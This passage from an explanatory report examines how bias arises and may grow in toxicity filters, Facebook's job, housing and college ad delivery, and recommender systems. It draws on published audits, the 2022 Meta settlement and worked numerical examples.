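An obvious remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data. Bringing the toxic share of comments containing "gay" down to the average of 9.6% would take another 2,500 harmless comments with the word. The problem had arisen because such comments were scarce, so Dixon and colleagues instead used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, covering the most affected terms. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced the examples separately for each range of lengths.

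They tested the new filter on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting different identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each term, they compared the share of harmless sentences the filter flagged with the share across all terms. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come just from having more text. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the new filter ranked toxic comments above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before.

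However, more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained, and the method helps only with words that engineers have thought to list. Short template sentences also represent real discussion poorly. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced new measures of bias and a large test set of real comments built by Jigsaw's researchers.

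The harm from a biased score depends on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. But if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Raters who misread a dialect

Adding harmless examples does not help if raters label them as offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from African American English, in which "his ass" can simply mean "him". Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%.

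Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train filters. One had 24,783 tweets, which its makers found by starting from a list of hate speech terms, and the other had 99,996. Paid raters sorted the tweets into categories such as "offensive", "abusive", "hateful" and "none". Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a word-based model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data. In both collections, the more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to call it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

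They then trained a filter on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labeled "offensive", the first filter labeled 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets abusive. Of the tweets that raters had labeled abusive, hateful or spam, it let through 30.5% of the white-aligned ones by labeling them "none", compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

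Checking only overall accuracy would have hidden the first filter's problem, because the filter was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Raters had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a filter could score well by labeling almost everything in AAE offensive.

These figures alone do not prove that raters misjudged AAE. A search that starts from hate speech terms finds AAE speakers mainly when they use words on the list, so the collection may contain few of their ordinary tweets. Sap and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per condition.

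Workers given no extra information said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That share fell to 33.1% when workers saw a dialect label and to 30.1% when they were instructed to think about the author's race. The race instructions also reduced the share of ratings in which workers said they were offended themselves, from 26.9% to 18.0%, while the dialect label alone made no significant difference to this share.

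The text of the tweets was the same in all three conditions, so what raters know about an author affects the labels. It is less clear which labels are right, because three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not report whether a filter trained on the new labels would treat AAE more fairly.

### Inferring dialect from words

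The study's dialect estimates have a weakness that matters more here than it did for autocomplete. Raters often find some of the words the model associates with AAE offensive, such as "ass" and one form of the n-word. A tweet containing one of these words is more likely both to count as AAE and to be labeled offensive, so the measured gap could reflect a few words more than the dialect as a whole. The model's estimates also correlated only weakly (0.21) with people's self-reported race.

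Sap and colleagues partly answered this objection with 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The first filter gave Black authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. The gap had been larger, 38.7% compared with 18.5%, when the comparison relied on dialect estimated from the words in tweets.

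Sap and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison depends on the average tweet being equally toxic in both groups. Because it also includes Black authors' tweets in mainstream English, it probably understates the problem for people who write mostly in AAE.

### Whose posts disappear

Tests of toxicity filters do not show how many people lose posts because of the filters. Platforms rarely explain their decisions, and Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that this makes bias in removals difficult to assess.

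*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) analysed survey answers from 909 people. Transgender people, Black people and political conservatives reported losing posts or accounts more often than others. The study also examined what 207 participants said about the removals. Black participants had often lost posts about racism or racial justice. Trans participants had lost posts about being trans or queer, and posts that platforms had classed as "adult" although they seemed to follow the rules. Conservatives more often described losing misinformation, hate speech or other material that the rules prohibited.

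Two groups can therefore have posts removed at equal rates and still be treated quite differently. But the study relied on participants' descriptions of their own removals, and people are not neutral judges of whether their posts broke a rule. It also didn't separate removals by a filter from those made by a human moderator or prompted by another user's complaint, so it can't show how many were due to biased training data.

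Hostile users can get a group's posts removed by reporting them. Haimson and colleagues review research describing trans people who lost their Tinder accounts after other users reported them as "fake". Some users also report pictures that violate their own sexist or homophobic norms. If a platform trained a filter on reports that had led to removals, these users' prejudices would become training labels.

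Organised groups could do this on purpose by reporting the same person many times. No published study seems to have measured how often such campaigns succeed or traced false reports into a filter's training data. The risk is plausible but less well documented than cases of chatbots learning to insult people from hostile messages, which a later section covers.

### From deleted comments to the next model

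A feedback loop could start if a filter drives away people who use a word harmlessly. Suppose that half the harmless comments containing "gay" disappeared because the people who wrote them gave up, while the insults continued. The toxic share of comments with the word would rise from the 58% in the table above to 73%, and a new filter trained on them would be even more likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse. If the filter mainly discouraged people who post insults, the share would fall instead. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which wrongful removals of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and leave platforms. No study seems to have shown that such departures changed the data used to train a later filter.

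There is better evidence that filters change the training data of other systems. Companies that build language models often score the text they collect and discard what a filter flags. *Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to remove text from training data. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have both reported using it this way. Perspective too often flags writing by AAE speakers and posts about gay and trans people, so this filtering removes more of these groups' writing than of other people's.

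In another 61 papers, researchers used Perspective to judge language models. A model trained on little harmless African American English (AAE) may avoid the dialect altogether, and Perspective would then give its output a good score. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call this amplification because the test rewards the result of the filter's mistakes. They acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence, and they did not measure whether any group's treatment got worse from one model to the next.

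Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, so it would have been a good place to look for growing bias, but Jigsaw did not number the versions or publish a full record of the changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, and after the closure nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat the old tests. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare new filters with Perspective.

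### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Commercial filters still gave sentences higher toxicity scores for containing the word "gay" years after Dixon and colleagues described the problem. *Lost in Moderation* reports on five million queries sent to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. In one experiment, researchers replaced a term for a majority group with one for a minority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Using "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people often lowered the score.

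The filters also missed much of the hate speech that did not use obvious words. On a partly machine-written collection of subtle hate speech, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On a collection of short, explicit posts, the five services missed 4% to 21% of the hate speech but flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless posts. A filter can therefore remove a group's own posts while letting through many of the attacks on that group.

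Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the test labels. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the sentences that were labelled harmless but flagged by the services, and judged between 2% and 13% of them to be hateful, depending on the service. This is too few to explain the high error rates.

Filters built on large language models should be better at interpreting words whose meaning depends on context. Some also let a website write its rules in plain language, so it can tell the filter to allow a slur when members of the targeted group use it among themselves, which linguists call a "reclaimed" use. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four models made for moderation, and Perspective on 300 posts. Each post contained the n-word, an anti-gay slur or an insult for women, and at least five members of the relevant community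 had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

The systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words. Moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

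Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This helped four of the six systems that could take them and made the other two worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, and its score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, so a website that adopted this fix would probably miss more abuse.

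The test was harder for the models than for the human raters, who judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group. WildGuard, for example, had only the text, and no reader could reliably tell whether a three-word post by a stranger was a greeting or an insult. WildGuard's makers also designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The systems tested belong to the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores may understate what a platform could achieve now.

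Older filters often had little training in the languages and words used outside the United States. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma people. Over a month, 22 members of these communities collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained why. Many chose posts that they had complained about but moderators had left up.

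Das and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to these explanations so it could look up relevant ones before judging a post. In one post, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the Chakma's home region that they did not know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post without the explanations, but with them it called the post dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. A Chakma expert considered the second response more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 missed a sexual insult aimed at Indigenous women both with and without the explanations.

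The evaluation involved only two experts and 15 users, and it produced no error rate. The test posts came from the same collection as the explanations, so GPT-4 could sometimes look up the community's view of the post it was judging. New posts would be a harder test. Members of a community may also disagree about what offends them. Several of the examples concerned criticism of idol worship. Many Hindus find such criticism insulting, but the Hindu expert noted that some schools of Hinduism also reject idols. A filter that learned only the more common view could flag posts by Hindus from those schools.

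## Job, housing and college ads on Facebook

Facebook's ad system uses records of clicks and other behaviour to predict who will respond to an ad, and these predictions affect who sees it. US law prohibits discrimination in ads for jobs, housing and credit. When researchers placed test ads that were open to everyone, Facebook showed some job ads mostly to men and others mostly to Black users. These audits of the live system are strong evidence that it shows job ads unevenly, but weaker evidence on whether it enlarges the existing division of jobs between groups or only copies it.

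### How the auction works

An advertiser first chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and a budget. The budget rarely covers the whole audience, so Facebook's owner, Meta, has to pick who actually sees the ad. Each time a user could see one, Meta runs an automatic auction between all the ads aimed at that user and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

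total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. All three quantities then come from Meta's models, and the advertiser sees none of them.

Suppose a warehouse bids $1 for each click on a job ad. The model predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.8% of women who see the ad will click on it, and the quality score is worth half a cent. The ad's total value is then 2.5 cents for a man and 2.3 cents for a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 2.4 cents, Facebook shows the job ad to all of the men and none of the women, although the women are only 10% less likely to click.

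In practice the competition varies. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 2 to 3 cents, the job ad wins half of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. If there are as many auctions for men as for women, 62.5% of the people who see the ad are men. If everyone had seen it, 52.6% of those who clicked would have been men. The auction can therefore turn a small difference in how often men and women click into a much larger difference in who sees the ad, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

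It also skews the data for the next model. In this example, men supply about 65% of the recorded clicks. A model can correct for this imbalance by comparing clicks with views, but it still has less data about women, much as a lender has little data about people it turns down.

Prices can produce the same skew even when the predictions are equal. If the model expects 2.0% of both sexes to click, but rival advertisers pay 0.2 cents more to reach women, the job ad again wins 50% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) found signs of this by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. A small employer's ad could therefore reach a smaller share of women than the same ad from a large employer, without either employer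 knowing.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget and audience the same and varied only the ad. They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five photographs for each. All the ads ran at the same time, so every job faced the same competition from other advertisers, and that competition could not explain differences between jobs.

Facebook tells advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which are public and list race. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from one set of areas and about 890,000 Black voters from another, so a viewer's location indicated their race. About 10% of the views came from outside these areas, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

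Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, 75% Black for taxi driving jobs, and over 65% female and over 75% Black for janitor jobs.

These shares need to be compared with the audience an ordinary ad would have reached. Ali and colleagues had also advertised a list of the year's best albums to the same voters, and 45% of the people who saw it were white. Compared with that rough baseline, the white share was 27 points higher for the lumber ads, and the Black share was 20 points higher for the taxi ads.

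Some ads for homes in North Carolina reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was only 51% Black. A generic ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black in this test. Compared with that ad, the housing ads that stood out were the ones that reached fewer Black users. For these ads, the researchers swapped the areas from which they had taken Black and white voters and repeated the test, so local tastes in housing are an unlikely explanation.

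Ali and colleagues stress that they measured only their own ads and cannot say how job or housing ads in general fare. Examples in Brody's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025) suggest that real advertisers get similar results. In one, a construction workers' union bought ads that featured women and were open to both sexes, but two-thirds of the people who saw them were men.

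### Pictures that nobody could see

Users' clicks don't seem to fully explain why Facebook shows some ads mostly to men and others mostly to women. Ali and colleagues tested this with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. Both audiences were skewed from the start, before many people could have responded. Meta might still argue that its system only follows what users do, for example by learning to show an ad for lumber jobs to men if more men click on it in its first hour, but that would not account for a skew this early.

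The picture had the largest effect on who saw each ad. With a blank picture and no text, the two ads' audiences were 48% and 40% men, a difference apparently due to the websites the ads linked to. Adding a headline or text made little difference, but adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

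The researchers tested whether software was analyzing the pictures by making ten of them almost completely transparent, five that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women. To users, each picture looked like a white square. Every ad had the same headline, text and link.

When the ads were open to all adults in the United States, men made up about 58% of the audience for ads with hidden "male" pictures and about 44% for ads with hidden "female" pictures. Ads with visible versions of the pictures reached similar audiences. People could not have responded differently to pictures they could not see, so the skew must have come from Facebook's automatic predictions about the content.

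The test shows that Facebook's system can steer an ad by sex before anyone has reacted to it. It exploited a technical oversight to separate the prediction from the response, which an advertiser would never do, so it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong for ordinary pictures. The software may have learned from millions of earlier clicks that men respond more to certain images, and may have been right on average.

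### Interest, qualifications and the existing division of jobs

Part of the skew in job ads could reflect real differences in who is qualified. Showing an ad for nurses mainly to trained nurses would reach more women than men, and few people would object. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed an audit that allowed for this by comparing ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different shares of men and women. One pair was delivering pizza for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and delivering groceries for Instacart, which had many more women.

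On Facebook, the two ads in a pair reached different mixes of men and women, which should not happen if qualifications explained the skew. Brody reports that the difference between the sexes was statistically significant on Facebook, but not when the researchers ran the same ads on LinkedIn. This suggests that advertising these jobs online does not inevitably produce the skew, though the two sites have different users and sell ads differently.

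In 2024 the same three researchers compared how Facebook delivered ads for public and for-profit colleges. For-profit colleges in the United States have often recruited heavily among Black students. Facebook disproportionately showed the for-profit colleges' ads to Black users and the public colleges' ads to white users, although the advertiser had not asked for either. Both kinds of ad offer a college education to the same audience, so it is hard to see how qualifications could explain the difference.

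Neither audit rules out a difference in interest. Women may click more often on an ad from a company where they know other women work. Brody responds with a 1950 case about segregated railway dining, in which the US Supreme Court held that low demand from Black passengers as a group did not justify refusing service to one of them. It was no defence that "on the average, persons like him are served". On this view, a woman who wants a lumber job has a complaint even if the prediction about women in general is accurate. The argument is persuasive for jobs and homes, where missing one ad may matter a great deal to somebody, but much less so for albums.

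The direction of the skew in the later audits suggests that Facebook's system copied existing patterns, because its ad audiences followed the existing workforces and student bodies. The size of the skew is harder to interpret. Suppose an ad for cashiers at a supermarket chain reaches an audience that is 85% women. If 70% of the chain's cashiers are women, the audience is 15 points more female than the workforce. If 90% are women, it is 5 points less female. Ali and colleagues compared ads with each other and not with the people who held the jobs, so their figures cannot be used to tell whether Facebook amplified or reduced the existing imbalance. The workforce is also only a proxy for the data that Facebook's models learned from, which outsiders have never seen.

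The best evidence that Facebook's system enlarges differences in how men and women respond to ads comes from two tests of ad images. In one, the images were hidden from users, so men and women could not have responded to them differently, yet the male share of the audience still differed by about 14 points between ads. In the other, swapping the images reversed the audiences without a detectable change in how men and women clicked. Both tests used lifestyle ads, so applying the results to job ads is an inference, but the same auction handles both.

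No audit has shown the gap growing from one retraining to the next. A feedback loop could form through the labour market. If fewer women see ads for lumber jobs, fewer apply, the workforce stays male, and later users' clicks reflect that. Researchers would have to follow both the ads and the hiring for years to test this.

### The settlement of 2022

The first efforts against discrimination in Facebook ads focused on advertisers' choices. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. But the US Department of Justice said the settlement did not cover how Facebook's own algorithms delivered the ads, according to Claims Journal (2022).

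In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged that Meta had let advertisers use characteristics such as race and sex to choose who could see the ads, and that Meta's algorithms also relied partly on such characteristics. Meta settled. According to the department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company paid $115,054, the largest penalty the housing law then allowed, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's delivery while the ad is running.

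The system starts from each group's eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all ads seen in the previous 30 days by the people who could be shown the ad in question. If an ad is open to 100 women who each saw 300 ads in that time and 100 men who each saw 200, the eligible ratio is 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. The ratios differ, even though there are as many men as women, because people who use Facebook more count for more.

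The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views that this particular ad has had so far. The settlement compares the two ratios with a measure that it calls variance, which differs from the usual statistical meaning of the word:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If the delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women and both eligible ratios are 0.5, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for delivery to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers African American, Hispanic, white and all other users.

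Meta and the department agreed on targets in January 2023. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance must be 10% or less on 91.7% of ads for sex and 81.0% for race. It must be 5% or less on 84.5% of these ads for sex and 61.0% for race. The targets for ads with at least 300 views are slightly lower.

To meet them, Meta's system measures an ad's variance at intervals and multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning the next auctions. The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. It predicts from past data which change would bring the ratios closer together.

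The warehouse ad shows why the direction matters. With 1,000 auctions for each sex and eligible ratios of 0.5, the results would be:

| Change to the bid | Views by men | Views by women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 300 | 12.5% |
| About 11% higher for women | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 10% lower for men | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the variance completely, but the second does not show the job to any more women. Researchers call this levelling down. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement allows it, because the targets do not cover how many people see an ad.

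### Estimating race in order to balance it

Users tell Facebook their sex, but the company does not ask Americans their race, so the system has to estimate it. Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard method that combines a person's surname with their postcode. For each racial group, the method multiplies two numbers:

share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in this area.

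It then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a postcode is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, so a person with that surname in that postcode has a 57% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a user to the most likely group if its probability reaches 50%, so it would count everyone with this surname and postcode as Black and be wrong about 43% of them.

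Such errors can hide a disparity. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white users, and a method misclassifies one in five of each group. If an ad's true audience is 66% Black and 34% white, its true variance is 16%. The method would count 59.6% of the audience as Black (four-fifths of the 66 and one-fifth of the 34) and report a variance of 9.6%, so the ad would pass the 10% test. Imana and colleagues recommend methods that account for this uncertainty.

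Leaving race out would not stop it from affecting the predictions, just as it did not for the hospital score, and Meta would be unable to measure the result. Estimating users' race seems justified here if Meta uses the estimate for nothing else, but outsiders cannot check that. Some people will still object to any company estimating their race, especially one that holds so much other information about them.

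Meta also adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Imana and colleagues doubt that this protects much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. Meta could also blame the noise if an outside test disagreed with its figures.

### Testing the correction from outside

The settlement requires an independent reviewer. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the department consented, and Meta pays the firm. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, and the firm recalculates the variance and checks whether Meta met the targets. Guidehouse doesn't run test ads, see internal data or receive information about costs.

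Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They bought each ad twice, once with a housing label, which switches on the correction, and once without the label. Mislabelling a real housing ad would have broken the rules, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial service. They ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure variance by race and half by sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget.

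By the settlement's measure, the correction worked. In all 18 pairs, the variance for race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, and in 15 pairs the correction brought it below 5%. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads. This is partly circular, because corrected ads will naturally be close to their own average. However, an independent check supports the estimate. The voter lists were half Black and half white, but about 43% of the people Facebook matched to accounts were Black, which is close to the corrected ads' average of 42%.

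On average, the correction also cut the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. The hair product ad normally reached mostly Black women. In four of the six pairs tested for levelling down, both of the groups compared saw less of this ad when the correction was on.

Whether that loss of reach is too large depends on the ad. A landlord with one flat needs only one tenant, so who sees the ad may matter more than how many people do. An employer with 500 vacancies loses more by reaching fewer people. The averages come from very small, one-day campaigns on separate audiences, where competition may have differed, and a large advertiser might see a different effect.

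The settlement's wording leaves other gaps. It counts views rather than people, so if equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an ad, showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight, regardless of how many views it gets. Imana and colleagues analysed about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion total views, assuming that 19% of the ads could miss the target for race, as the settlement allows. If those were the largest ads, 79% of all views would go uncorrected. The rules permit this, but there is no evidence that Meta favours large advertisers in this way.

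Meta said in 2022 that it would also use the system for job and credit ads, although the settlement covers only housing. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60%, not far below the 60 to 65% with no label. They tested one ad on three audiences, but the variance stayed above 10% for both the job and credit labels. Meta had apparently set looser limits, or none, for job and credit ads, where no court required them.

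According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta kept the housing targets after that date, loosened them or dropped the system.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction. They split the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people from each group, at a lower cost per person.

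Running a separate campaign for each group helps because each group has its own budget, so the auction cannot spend all the money on a group that is cheaper to reach or more likely to click. Advertisers can also understand this method, whereas they cannot see Meta's bid adjustments.

Spending equally on each group does not guarantee equal audiences, though. If women cost twice as much to reach as men, spending $10 on each group will reach twice as many men. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers choose people by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself using the same uncertain estimates. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as more characteristics are added. Imana and colleagues do not present the method as a finished solution, but it shows that an ad can reach a balanced audience without reaching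 fewer people.

### Rulings in Europe and a lawsuit in Washington

The American settlement does not apply in Europe, where two public bodies have examined job ads on Facebook. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex when showing job ads to Dutch users. On 10 October 2025 France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral system had put people of one sex at a disadvantage. Both cases drew on test ads placed by the campaign group Global Witness. The two bodies are not courts and their findings do not bind Meta, which said it disagreed with the French one.

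College ads were also outside the settlement, and they are the subject of a lawsuit in Washington, DC. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, accuses Meta in its *Complaint* (2025) of steering ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. It relies on the 2024 audit and argues that the steering does harm because for-profit colleges leave students with the most debt and their students are less likely to graduate than those at public colleges.

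The complaint also describes how race could affect the predictions even if no one records it. Meta tracks which groups users join, such as "Black Girls RUN! Washington, D.C.", and how long they spend there. It also receives data from code on other websites. On the site of the ACT, a college entrance exam, this code registered clicks about students' ethnicity. These are allegations, and they do not show how much weight, if any, Meta's models give to such data.

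Meta's general defence, as Brody describes it, is that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any differences will even out at scale. Brody is an opponent who used to lead the legal team behind the lawsuit. Differences could plausibly even out if the errors were random, with one college's ad reaching too many Black users and a similar college's too few. But they won't if ads for the same kind of college skew toward the same racial group, as the 2024 audit found.

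Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 24 July, rejected all of its arguments. Meta said the Equal Rights Center had not identified consumers it could sue on behalf of. The judge replied that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a clear enough group. Meta also said the complaint showed neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified difference in outcomes. The judge found that the complaint linked a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, to a specific disparity, which was enough at this stage.

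Meta's broadest argument relied on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Meta argued that it could not be liable for the ads because the colleges had written them. The judge disagreed because the alleged harm came from Meta's choice of who saw the ads, not from their content. Ali and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that their findings might make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers, and the ruling follows that reasoning.

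The ruling also allowed a claim under consumer law. Meta tells users it shows them relevant and valuable ads, and the Equal Rights Center says this is misleading if race partly determines who gets them. Brody hopes other states will use their consumer laws in the same way while the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement.

The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the order does not decide whether Meta discriminated. The case was still pending in November 2025. To win at trial, the Equal Rights Center would have to prove the steering. Meta's internal records could show the predicted action rates for Black and white users and how often each group actually clicked, which the audits could not.

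## Film and music recommendations

Film and music services predict what people will click much as Facebook does for ads, but without an advertiser's bid. Their recommendations can harm listeners and viewers, who may get suggestions better suited to the majority, and artists, who may lose an audience and income because the service rarely suggests their work. Researchers have found both problems in models trained on real records. Nearly all the evidence on whether these problems grow over time comes from simulations, and their results conflict.

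### Five viewers and four films

Many services use collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. Suppose a site has five users and four films, one of them a drama in sign language. A tick means that the user watched the film to the end, which the site treats as liking it.

| | Heist film | Space film | Comedy | Signed drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | |
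| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Cleo | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Dev | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Eve | ✓ | | | ✓ |

A simple recommender scores each film a user has not seen by counting how many films each of its viewers has in common with the user, then adding up the counts. For Ana, the comedy scores 2, because she has one film in common with Cleo and one with Dev. The signed drama scores 1, because she has one film in common with Eve, so the site offers Ana the comedy.

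Suppose Eve is deaf and mostly wants films in sign language. Eve's highest score is 2, for the space film, because Ana and Ben also watched the heist film. But nearly everyone watched the heist film, so it is weak evidence of Eve's tastes. The signed drama is much stronger evidence, but the site cannot use it because nobody else has watched it. Adding a thousand users like Ana would not help, because the site needs users who share Eve's tastes and have already found other films that Eve would enjoy.

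Larger services usually replace the counting with a model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a common type that gives every user and every film a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. The model predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the matching numbers in their lists and adding up the results. If each list had only two numbers, one for romance and one for horror, a user with 0.9 and 0.1 and a film with 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.74. In practice the numbers have no set meaning. Training sets them to the values that best fit the records, so a taste that few people share has little influence on them.

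### One round of selective observation

Suppose the site offers each user their top-scoring film. Ana and Ben get the comedy, Cleo and Eve get the space film, and Dev gets the heist film. Everyone watches their film to the end, although Eve does not enjoy hers.

The heist and space films now have five viewers each and the comedy has four, but the signed drama still has one. Its share of all viewings has dropped from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15. The site has no data on whether the other four users would like the drama, because it never offered it to them.

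Eve's record has also become misleading. Eve now shares two films with each of the others, so the comedy's score for Eve rises from 1 to 8. Signed films have fallen from half of Eve's record to a third, although Eve's tastes haven't changed. With only four films, the site would next have to offer the signed drama to the others, since they have seen everything else, but a real site would have thousands of popular films to offer first.

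If Eve had turned off the space film after five minutes, the site could have used that to improve its suggestions. The outcome therefore depends on how people respond to poor suggestions, and every simulation has to include an assumption about that.

A recommender can also favour popular items before any feedback loop begins. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model from the streaming service Deezer, trained on Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the playlists were even more common in the recommendations, while many rare songs were never recommended.

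### Twenty rounds of film ratings

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated what happens when this continues. They started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. Of the 6,040 users, 1,709 were women, who gave about a quarter of the ratings.

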